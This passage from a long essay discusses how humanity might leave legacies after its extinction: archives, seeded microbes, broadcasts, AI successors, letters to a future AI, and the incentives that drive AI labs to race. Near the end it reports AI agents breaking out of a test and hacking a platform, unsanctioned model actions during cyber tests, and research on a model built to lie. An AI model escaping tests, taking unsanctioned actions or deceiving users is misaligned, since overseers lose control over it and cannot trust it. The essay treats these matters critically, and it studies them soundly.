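Turchin and Denkenberger describe their plan as a kind of trade in which humans send knowledge that helps the later civilization survive, and that civilization recreates humans in return. They call the deal "acausal" because the two parties can never meet or negotiate, and each can only act on what it expects of the other. They admit that the finders could defect by using the knowledge without using the DNA to recreate humans.

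Selfish finders would have little reason to revive anyone. They would already have the knowledge, and, as in the last round of a repeated game, extinct humans could neither reward nor punish them. Humans could make revival a condition only by locking part of the knowledge away until someone had been revived, and finders advanced enough to revive a human would probably not need what was locked away.

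The finders might have other motives for reviving humans. They might feel grateful, especially if they found the warning early enough to save them. They might be curious, like people who want to bring back the mammoth. They might also worry about their own extinction and hope that reviving their predecessors would encourage a still later species to do the same for them. That hope depends on the later species learning what they did and thinking in the same way.

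The finders would also have good reasons not to revive humans. Humans might have caused their own extinction, and reviving a species that had destroyed itself could look reckless. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore propose that the message explain that revival is safe, that humans very much wanted it, and that the finders should wait until their own technology surpasses ours. They add that the finders could infer that humans had probably died out before building a powerful AI, since otherwise a later civilization might not have arisen.

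The finders might also hesitate to revive humans out of concern for the people they would create. Many people think it would be wrong to recreate Neanderthals, who might suffer in a world that does not suit them. A human child raised by another species, without human culture, could suffer in the same way, so the archive would need films of family life and child-rearing as well as DNA. Even then, the first children would depend on guardians who knew human parenting only from recordings.

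If all this succeeded, a small number of people might live for an uncertain time among a more powerful species. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that this would probably add much less value than having one civilization where there would otherwise be none. By their reasoning, warning the later civilization matters more than preserving human DNA. Someone who cares specifically about human beings might still value the revival more.

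### What people have already stored

Several groups have made archives meant to last thousands of years or more. The table gives the lifetimes that their makers or admirers claim.

| Archive | Contents and location | Intended readers | Claimed lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta disk | Samples of human languages, etched in nickel | People thousands of years from now | About 10,000 years |
| Memory of Mankind | Texts and images on ceramic plates in an Austrian salt mine | Future humans | A million years |
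| Southampton genome crystal | The human genome in glass, kept in the same mine | Anyone able to restore humanity | Billions of years |
| The Last Pictures | 100 images on a communications satellite | Far-future or alien finders | Billions of years |
| Lunar library | Wikipedia, books and languages, etched in nickel on the Moon | Human survivors or a later species | Millions of years or more |

No one has observed any of these materials for even a century, so engineers estimate their lifetimes by heating samples, measuring how quickly they deteriorate, and extrapolating to lower temperatures. Such tests suggested that disks of tungsten in silicon nitride could last a million years at room temperature. The glass that researchers at the University of Southampton use is claimed to last 13 billion years at 190°C. A coin-sized piece could supposedly hold 360 terabytes, but when Turchin and Denkenberger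 wrote, researchers had recorded only a short text. In 2024, the Southampton team stored the full human genome.

Heating a material shows how it decays, but not whether its storage site will survive. The Austrian salt mine is in the Alps, part of a long belt of colliding land where, according to Holland, very little will be preserved. The crystal may be able to last billions of years, but the mountain around it will not. Memory of Mankind's claim of only a million years is more plausible. The project also gives people small ceramic tokens with maps to the mine, similar to Christiano's maps, though Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that the tokens would survive for millions of years.

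The lunar library reached the Moon in 2024. It lies on the surface, where Turchin and Denkenberger expect meteorites to destroy landers within about ten million years, a tenth of the time until their second period. It also lacks the kind of marker they propose. Scientific American reports that the library will be there "effectively, forever", which may be true on the scale of human history. Lunar Mission One, a British project, planned to bury data and human hair at least 20 meters down near the south pole, but it was already short of money by 2018.

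Most of these projects mainly concern cultural memory. The Long Now Foundation, which made the Rosetta disk, wants to help people read old languages. *The Apkallu Initiative* (Long, 2018) proposes an artefact to help a small remnant of humanity, who would share our senses and perhaps some of our words, rebuild. The Last Pictures is a work of art, and Klaes (2013), in *The Last Pictures*, asks how its eventual finders would interpret it. The genome crystal addresses extinction directly. The Arch Mission Foundation, which led the lunar library, has both human survivors and later species in mind.

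In Noema's *Estate Planning for Humanity*, the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins compares such messages to a castaway's note in a bottle, written so that someone will know what happened to her. This is close to Altshuler's view that people want to leave traces of who they were. Others hope that something will carry on from humanity, so they write letters to future AI, such as *epistle to the successor*, or propose sending life to other planets.

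What people would send depends on whether they want to be remembered or to help the readers. Someone who wants to be remembered can send everything, and the lunar library includes the whole of Wikipedia. Christiano's approach is to choose carefully and leave out whatever might help the readers destroy themselves. This would exclude an encyclopedia that explains nuclear fission and genetic engineering, as well as the snapshot of the internet that Turchin and Denkenberger recommend.

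### Whether the money would do more in prevention

After talking to people about storage and landmarks, Christiano raised his estimate of the cost from $10 million to about $100 million. He expected most of the money to go toward the landmark, leaving enough to pay a few people for several years to work out what to write.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something other than AI will kill everyone this century. Making that outcome 1/300 less bad would be worth as much as reducing its probability by about 0.003 percentage points. If the chance of extinction from AI is 10%, spending the same $100 million on AI safety would do more good if it cut that chance by more than 1/3,000, from 10% to just under 9.997%. If large animals would survive only a tenth of the other disasters, as in the earlier example, the cut would have to be only 1/15,000. Nobody can measure effects this small, but the spending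 would not have to achieve much to be the better choice. Christiano thought that any workable way to reduce the risk from AI would probably be a better use of money, and Turchin and Denkenberger do not claim that their plan is more cost-effective than other ways of reducing existential risk.

Prevention also helps people alive now. A program against engineered disease could save lives in an ordinary epidemic even if extinction was never close, while a message in a Russian iron mine is useful only if everyone has died.

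Very cheap versions are easier to defend. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that adding a 20-gram disk to a lunar mission that was already planned would cost about $20,000, although they thought a single disk would almost certainly be lost. Christiano did not think the larger project was ready for funding. He suggested first finding out whether any landmark could last, then spending a few months on what to say and how much good the message might do. If no landmark would work, the project could be dropped after spending far less than $10 million.

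## Sending life, signals or machine minds to outlast humanity

In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), humanity tries to leave a legacy that, unlike an archive, does not depend on someone finding it. Two billion years from now, the last human species lives on Neptune and learns that a disorder spreading among the stars has reached the Sun and will soon kill everyone. These people cannot escape, so they plan to release artificial particles that the Sun's radiation will carry to other stars. They hope that some of the particles will combine into simple organisms that tend to evolve toward human nature. The narrator has little hope that the attempt will work, but they go ahead with it.

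### Microbes for other planets

*Directed Panspermia* (Crick and Orgel, 1973) asked whether another civilization had seeded the Earth with life. Crick had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Orgel was a chemist who studied the origin of life. They argued that if people could seed a lifeless planet in the foreseeable future, an older civilization could have seeded this one, and that the galaxy is old enough for such a civilization to have arisen before the Earth formed.

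Crick and Orgel pictured an uncrewed ship carrying a tonne of microbes. At a thousandth of the speed of light, such ships could reach most planets in the galaxy within 100 million years. Microbes would travel better than mice or people because they are tiny, survive long freezing and might grow on a planet without oxygen. Crick and Orgel thought there was too little evidence to say how likely it was that any of this had happened.

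The senders would gain nothing directly, so Crick and Orgel suggested that they might want to show off their technology or might feel "some form of missionary zeal". They thought humans might feel it too if they became convinced that they were alone, given the precarious state of the Earth. Jivkova's essay *Last and First Men*, named after Stapledon's novel, describes the imagined senders as trying to preserve their own race, but launching bacteria would not preserve the species that sent them. Crick and Orgel also insisted that nobody should risk infecting another planet until people knew much more about life elsewhere.

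The chemist Michael Mautner wants humans to send life to other worlds. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that this reverses the original meaning of "directed panspermia", in which another civilization sent life to Earth. Mautner became interested in the idea in the early 1970s, when the nuclear standoff made him doubt that humanity would survive, according to *Panspermia is meant to maintain Earth's evolutionary path* in Maclean's.

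*Directed Panspermia. 3. Strategies and Motivations for Seeding Star-Forming Clouds* (Mautner, 1997) describes how to send microbes to a cloud in Ophiuchus, 520 light-years away, where new stars are forming. The cloud is much easier to hit at that distance than a single planet. Sunlight would push a thin sail, 35 centimeters in radius, to about 150 kilometers a second, and the sail would then release a four-milligram packet of freeze-dried microbes. Billions of packets would make the trip, which would take about a million years. Gas in the cloud would slow the packets, and Mautner chose their size so that they would pass through the thin outer regions and stop in the dense ones where planets form. There they would break up into capsules less than a tenth of a millimeter wide. Comets and asteroids would sweep up the capsules and keep them frozen until dust or meteorites carried a few down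 to a young planet.

Mautner estimates that a planet would collect only one in every ten trillion microbes that reached a forming solar system, so landing a hundred capsules on it would take about 110 tonnes of microbes. He calculates that one gram would be enough for Fomalhaut, a nearby star with planets, and would cost $10 to launch. That price leaves out the ten million sails, which weigh about ten times as much as the microbes, and the work of making and aiming them. He also assumes that Fomalhaut has a habitable planet.

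Radiation might kill the microbes on the way. Mautner expects a dose of about two million rads over 100 light-years, which most species would not survive. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in a passage from *To seed or not to seed* quoted by Centauri Dreams, write that the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can withstand seven times as much when dried and frozen. But Ophiuchus is five times as far, which leaves little margin. Any survivors would at least have food. Mautner grew soil bacteria in water containing nutrients from a meteorite, and young planets probably collect a lot of similar material.

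*Prospects for Panspermia via Interstellar Objects like 3I/ATLAS* (Kakharov and Loeb, 2026) considers planting microbes in comets that pass through the solar system on their way to other stars, because ice would protect them better. A capsule that hit such a comet at 60 kilometers a second would release more than 400 times the energy of its own weight in TNT, so a spacecraft would have to match the comet's speed and land gently. At that speed the spacecraft would already be leaving the solar system, so the comet would shelter the microbes without carrying them any faster.

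### Whether to seed now, later or never

In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), Mautner bases his moral argument on the observation that all organisms act as though they were trying to survive and reproduce. He holds that things nobody can tell apart by observation are the same, so life really has the purpose of continuing itself. Humans share that purpose, he argues, so promoting life is good and destroying it is evil. But a forest fire also behaves as though it were trying to spread, and nobody thinks it has a purpose. Even if evolution gave humans a purpose, they could reasonably reject it, as people do when they decide not to have children.

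Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, makes a more modest case for sending life to other worlds. He imagines that the last person on Earth knows all life will die soon after her and could save some of it with a fair amount of effort, but chooses not to. He thinks most people would say she did wrong, although she harmed no human being. If so, they believe that a world with life is better than a dead one. Life may also be rare, in which case sending it elsewhere could extend its existence by billions of years.

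Sivula argues against waiting, even though the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, because humans could be gone much sooner and another species capable of the task would probably not evolve. Christiano was more hopeful that one could evolve from lizards. Soryl and Sandberg add that, as the universe expands, about three galaxies a year, with perhaps a billion habitable planets, move permanently out of reach. That is a tiny share of the billions of galaxies that remain. The risk of extinction matters far more, because if it were 1% a year, there would be about a 40% chance that a fifty-year delay would leave nobody to launch anything.

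A high risk of extinction is also a reason to spend the money on prevention. Sivula acknowledges that people who value only human beings would probably see seeding as a waste, because it doesn't help anyone in danger.

Critics most often object that the microbes could harm existing life on the target planet. Mautner answers that senders can choose solar systems too young to have any. If microbes did meet native life, he thinks they might merge with it into something new, and that "life will benefit" either way, though this would not help any species that lost out. His own calculations also undermine the plan to target only young systems, because many packets would miss and young solar systems would eject most of the comets that had picked up microbes. He expects most of what people launch to travel on through the galaxy, and counts this as an advantage. Sivula suggests checking a planet for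 life before releasing anything, which would require a probe larger than a four-milligram packet.

Successfully seeding a planet with microbes might be worse than failing if the microbes eventually evolved into animals that suffer. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, and only a handful of the young reach adulthood. Many die before they can feel anything, but predators, hunger and disease kill most of the rest. If most sentient animals live like this, a new biosphere could contain far more misery than happiness for billions of years. Sandberg says in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that it would then be better to leave the planet lifeless. The senders would also be responsible for creatures they could never help.

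Centauri Dreams is unconvinced, since all life involves suffering and people still choose to live. But that choice is weak evidence about whether life is good for tadpoles, though the claim that suffering predominates in nature is also disputed. Sivula concludes that humanity should hold back for now. Soryl and Sandberg want a moratorium until people can predict the long-term outcome, though it may never be possible to forecast evolution over billions of years. A moratorium would also be hard to enforce if Mautner is right that small groups could afford a mission.

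Seeding would preserve the chemistry of DNA, proteins and the genetic code that all known life shares, but no human being, language or idea. On Earth, about four billion years passed between the first life and the first technological society, so nobody would be around to value anything for a very long time, if ever. The cancer researcher in Scheffler's argument would still have no future patients. But seeding could give the last generation a project that could succeed after their own extinction, as it did for Stapledon's last men.

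### Why a civilization near its end might be loud

Broadcasting messages to the stars raises a similar dispute, because a powerful listener might be hostile. A species certain that it will soon die out has less to fear from such a listener, so it might broadcast as powerfully as it could. A species that gave itself a 90% chance of surviving the decade would still have most of its reasons for caution.

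Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (from the Greek for "last"), reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any civilization wants to be heard. He argues that the first alien civilization astronomers detect will probably be unusually bright, and may well be unstable or about to end. Astronomers often find extreme cases first. For example, the first confirmed planets beyond the solar system orbit a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets confirmed by December 2025 do.

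Kipping uses a simple model to show when this would happen. Suppose that every civilization is loud for a fraction $t$ of its existence and quiet for the rest. Astronomers can see a source that is four times as bright from twice as far away, and so throughout eight times the volume of space. If $L$ is brightness, the number of civilizations they could detect in a loud phase, compared with a quiet one, is roughly

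$$\frac{N_{\text{loud}}}{N_{\text{quiet}}} \approx t\left(\frac{L_{\text{loud}}}{L_{\text{quiet}}}\right)^{3/2}.$$

If $t$ is one in a million, or about four days in 10,000 years, loud civilizations dominate once they are more than 10,000 times brighter than quiet ones. To be that bright, a civilization would have to release 1% of its lifetime observable energy in those four days.

Kipping thinks a global nuclear war would be the brightest thing humanity could produce. In 1971, the astronomer James Elliot suggested detonating the world's nuclear weapons to attract attention. But a war would release far too little total energy to meet the model's condition. The world's arsenals contain roughly as much energy as people use in a week, while 1% of the energy used over 10,000 years at today's rate is a century's worth. A war could meet the condition only for a type of radiation that civilization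 otherwise hardly emits, such as gamma rays.

Kipping acknowledges that nobody has shown that loud civilizations would be easier to detect than the quiet majority. Even if they are, his hypothesis is about which civilizations astronomers would notice first, not how civilizations usually end, and a civilization could survive a loud phase. Giants in a late stage of life make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye but fewer than 1% of all stars. Similarly, the discovery of one dying civilization would be weak evidence that most civilizations destroy themselves.

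Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use "loud" in almost the opposite sense, for flourishing civilizations that spread across many galaxies and visibly change them. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, though none is yet visible from Earth.

The light of a nuclear war would pass each planet only once, over a few days, so only those watching at the time would see it. They would learn little more than that someone had existed. A deliberate broadcast could carry music or a warning, which might satisfy the wish Altshuler describes to leave a trace. It would continue people's work only if the listeners chose to take it up.

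### AI as humanity's heir

Machines could perhaps carry on human work themselves. According to *Will AI Be Alive?* in The New Atlantis, leading technologists openly want to build what many people call a successor species. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this hope its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought a person is a pattern of thought rather than a particular body, and he described an operation that would move a mind into a computer piece by piece. He also regarded machines that were not copies of anyone as humanity's children, because they would grow out of human culture. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and step aside once people had nothing left to contribute.

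Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not resist it. He has since defended this with four claims: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. If all four are true, AI may well take over, but that does not make the result good, because intelligence helps a system achieve its goals whether or not those goals are good. Sutton says that people can choose to be proud of their successors, as parents are of their children. Parents usually have better grounds for pride, because they pass on their biology, raise their children for years and do not expect their children to take what they have by force.

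Daniel Faggella, who interviews researchers about the long-term future of AI, wants people to be more selective about which machine minds outlast humanity. He defines a "worthy successor" as an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep creating new kinds of value. Most possible AIs might fail this test, including some powerful enough to take over.

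In a 2018 post, Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He distinguished an AI that can suffer or flourish from one whose preferences would lead to a good world. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a summary of his post, compares the first kind with animals, which many people think deserve moral consideration, though few of those people would want chimpanzees to run the planet. For the long-term future, Christiano cares mainly about an AI's preferences, because they would shape everything that came afterward. His best guess was that the most important question in moral philosophy at the time was which AIs would be good successors.

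Christiano explored the idea with a deliberately implausible plan. People would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would choose only a civilization that would be equally generous to another in the same position. To apply that test, they would have to predict how an alien society would use its power, which may be about as hard as making an AI safe. Rerunning evolution would also raise the same worry about suffering as seeding a planet. He still thought building an AI that does what people want would be better.

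Some moral views make an AI heir easier to accept. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* explains that under standard total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total welfare, anything conscious matters morally. A happy machine would count as much as an equally happy person. But no one has shown that any AI is conscious or that a superintelligence would be, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. A system that has learned from human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has them, and it can discuss kindness without being kind. If the heir felt nothing, replacing billions of people with it would leave a world without welfare, which a utilitarian would consider a loss.

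Mautner opposes replacing humans with robots, even conscious ones, because this would end the biological life he wants to spread. He would accept heavily altered humans as long as they still reproduced through genes and proteins.

Most of the eight billion people alive would also have had no say in being replaced, even if a few engineers may see the machines as their children. On a person-affecting view, killing those people would be a catastrophe however well the machines lived afterward. The objection loses its force if humanity is dying out for some other reason. In an infertile world, building machine successors would take nothing from anyone, and people could decide for themselves whether they wanted them.

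An AI heir could also do more about the loss Scheffler describes than microbes or signals could. The historian of Bulgarian military history might have readers again, and a composer might have listeners, if the machines really understood and cared about such things. The cancer researcher would still have no patients. Johnston's demand for a future with worthwhile lives in it applies here too, because an unconscious AI could store and play every quartet without anyone there to enjoy the music.

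### Letters to a future AI

Some people have written to a future AI, since a message to a later civilization would do little about misaligned AI. In 2023, the economist James Miller and three co-authors, including Roman Yampolskiy, published a letter asking such an AI to spare humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter as *epistle to the successor*. He hopes developers will train AI systems on the text and that it will influence what those systems do later.

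The letter assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates people, so it appeals mainly to the AI's self-interest. The AI might later discover a reason to want humans, and sparing them now would probably take fewer resources than recreating them. It cannot rule out that it is in a simulation designed to test it. Aliens might judge its trustworthiness by how it treated the species that made it, and its own creations might follow its example. If the AI still thinks that human values require replacing humanity, the letter asks it to discuss the matter at length with a representative group of people first.

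A superintelligence would already know the letter's arguments and could judge them better than the people who wrote it. The appeals to fear are also weakest against an AI confident enough to attack, since it has presumably decided that nobody can punish it. The letter might do more good by influencing an AI that is still developing its aims, though one document is a tiny part of what such a system learns from. Chakrabarti calls the effort probably quixotic, but perhaps slightly more dignified than doing nothing.

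Unlike the other legacies, the letter tries to keep people alive. But an AI that accepted most of its arguments could satisfy them by keeping only a few thousand people in a reserve, enough to study, show to visiting aliens and breed from later. This would still be an existential catastrophe, even though humanity would not be extinct.

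## How the expectation of extinction has driven and restrained AI development

In February 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later, in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, he proposed to Elon Musk a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. He argued that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". By December, he and Musk had founded OpenAI with several others.

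Jacob Coxon also thought AI could kill everyone, and he quit Anthropic in September 2026. Fear of extinction alone cannot explain why one man started an AI company and the other left one. Their choices also depended on whether they thought others would build AI anyway, and whether they expected a company that feared the danger to behave better than its rivals.

### The argument for building first

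People who fear AI but still build it usually argue that others will build it whether or not they do, that they would be more careful than those others, and that only those who build the most advanced systems can influence how everyone else builds AI.

OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two of them as saying Musk feared that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could use artificial general intelligence to create a dictatorship. An episode in early 2026 gives some support to the idea that refusing is futile because a competitor will step in. Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Anthropic's models. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries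 grows* (2026).

A company can take over a rival's contract much more easily than it can match the rival's best model. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. If so, a decision by both to stop might matter a great deal. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes Coxon asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". If everyone able to stop believes that stopping is useless, it may be useless only because they all believe it.

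All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they said they left to create a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions but was not confident that this would go well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, says he thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems, and that good choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

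AI developers can easily believe they are more careful than their rivals. OpenAI began as the responsible alternative to Google, yet in July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. That model may have had more opportunities to misbehave, so the count does not show that Anthropic is less careful than OpenAI. Still, these incidents show that good intentions had not produced reliable control.

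Anthropic argues that it can influence AI development partly through research. For example, Evan Hubinger's team set out to build a version of the company's Claude model that deliberately lied to its users, in order to study whether safety training removes deception. Such work requires capable models. Amodei also argues that a successful, careful company puts pressure on its competitors, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice.

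Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, though he says a company in second place can still exert some pressure. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. That is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. A critique summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early staff and investors the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then releasing models that did.

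### When holding back is safer

Suppose a company thinks that its own AI would carry a 10% risk of extinction and its rival's a 30% risk. If both stopped, some danger would remain, say 2%. The company believes that whoever builds first will prevent anyone else from building, and it cares only about survival. If it holds back, and the chance that the rival also stops is $q$, the risk is

$$0.02q+0.30(1-q).$$

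This is below 10% only if $q$ is greater than about 71%. More generally, with a risk of $m$ from one's own AI, $r$ from the rival's and $h$ after a joint halt, holding back is safer when

$$q>\frac{r-m}{r-h}.$$

People who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Someone who puts the risk from the company's project at 90% and the risk from the rival's at 95% should hold back if there is more than about a 5% chance that the rival will too. Both projects would probably kill everyone, so the company's greater caution hardly matters. But someone who puts the risks at 1% and 10% should build even if the rival is certain to stop, because the company's project would be safer than a halt, which still leaves a 2% risk.

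The more rivals there are, the more likely each one must also be to stop. If there are five, each with an independent 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is 59%. Each would have to be about 94% likely to stop to meet the 71% threshold.

The case for building depends heavily on the assumption that the first AI prevents the others. Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many researchers expect this, because an AI that can improve itself would rapidly outgrow its competitors and could then shut them down. Some also think humanity needs an aligned superintelligence to survive in the long run. But if the first AI does not stop the second, humanity has to survive both. If a careful company's AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and its rival's carries an independent 30% risk, the total is 37%, compared with 30% if the rival builds alone. The careful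 company would have to reduce its rival's risk to about 22% to bring the total back to 30%. Amodei's race to the top would have to produce roughly this reduction if nobody wins outright.

### How expecting a race helps to cause one

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. The companies in the example above, however, would each prefer to stop if they were sure the other would too, since a 2% risk is better than a 10% risk. Economists call this an assurance game, and trustworthy inspections could be enough to get both companies to stop. Inspections would not be enough if a company would accept eight extra percentage points of risk in order to win.

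Suppose two companies both use the figures in the example. Neither wants a race, and each thinks it is the careful one. Each is 80% confident that the other will stop, so both hold back. A rumor then lowers one company's confidence to 60%, and it starts building. Its rival then has no hope of a joint halt, so it starts building too. If the true risk from either company's AI is 20%, their mutual suspicion has raised the danger from 2% to 20%.

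The history of the leading companies partly fits this pattern. OpenAI's founders set out to counter Google, and ChatGPT's success in 2022 pushed Google to release its own products faster. Former OpenAI employees had already founded Anthropic by then. In March 2023, Musk, who had left OpenAI, signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and within months he announced his own AI company, xAI. Founders could cite the existing companies as a reason to start another, which then became one more rival for the others to worry about.

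A company that holds back might also make its rival more careful. Suppose the rival's risk falls from 30% to 12% when nobody is chasing it. The chance that the rival will stop then only has to exceed 20%, instead of 71%, for holding back to be safer.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams will give up. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

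A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1-e$ if another team's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. The number $e$ measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When $\mu$ is 2, the gap between the most and least capable possible teams is twice as large as the advantage a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

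The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each win is worth $se$ more to it than a rival's win. But the team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, so the cut also adds $\varepsilon/n$ to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

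$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac1n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case in which skill matters more, with $\mu$ at 2.

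| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, which is a reason to encourage mergers and joint projects. But adding teams makes disaster less likely when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With $\mu$, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

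The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak will drop precautions to stay in contention. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety if the runner-up is close behind. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability and enmity both matter less. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and $\mu$ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) at 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

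The model's result does not mean that companies should keep inspectors out, because the model leaves out agreements, and companies can hardly check that a rival is keeping an agreement without learning something about its work. The model also assumes that teams know how much risk they are taking, but AI companies do not know this.

The model also suggests that the incentive to cut corners depends on which outcome people fear. Someone who expects an AI disaster to kill everyone should prefer almost any rival's success to that disaster, which implies a low $e$, and when $e$ is zero no team gains by cutting corners. Someone who expects a rival's success to bring a dictatorship has a high $e$. OpenAI's founders feared both outcomes, and their fear that Hassabis could become a dictator gave them a stronger reason to race than their fear of extinction did.

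### Statements, resignations and protests

AI company leaders have been more willing to support public warnings that asked for less. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask anyone to stop, unlike the pause letter that March, which none of the three signed. In October 2025, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and many others signed, but the heads of the three companies did not.

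The largest protest by staff came in July 2026, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text, which asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development but did not say that anyone should use them yet. Anthropic's leaders signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By one count, the signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz approves of the letter's vagueness about extinction, because it allowed people to sign without agreeing on the danger. Nate Soares finds the letter too mild. He argues that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers thought it as likely to collapse as AI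 is thought likely to cause extinction.

Other employees have left. Holod's *СМИ* (2025) cites an Axios count of at least ten people, including several senior managers, who had quit leading AI companies by June 2025 over serious concerns about the technology. Staff who stayed silent earlier may still have been worried. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

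Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than these. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and said that neither was acting responsibly. He also gave up his Anthropic shares, so he could not profit from the company's coming stock market listing. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without evidence of specific negligence, and another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, noted that he had revealed nothing secret. Forlini shares some of this criticism but thinks Coxon made it easier for other researchers to speak. Coxon mainly asked them to demand different conditions, a request that is hard to turn into a law.

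People outside the AI companies have made more specific demands. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, asking the company to stop racing toward superintelligence. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) includes a photograph of people marching against AI extinction and for tighter regulation. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

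Paul Christiano, by contrast, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post. He also joined the foundation's safety committee, and he can observe meetings of the company's own board but not vote. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that he took the position despite saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. It also reports that the safety committee has the final say on releasing new models, so he may have more power over OpenAI than Coxon had as a researcher. But his appointment could also reassure the public about a company he considers too dangerous.

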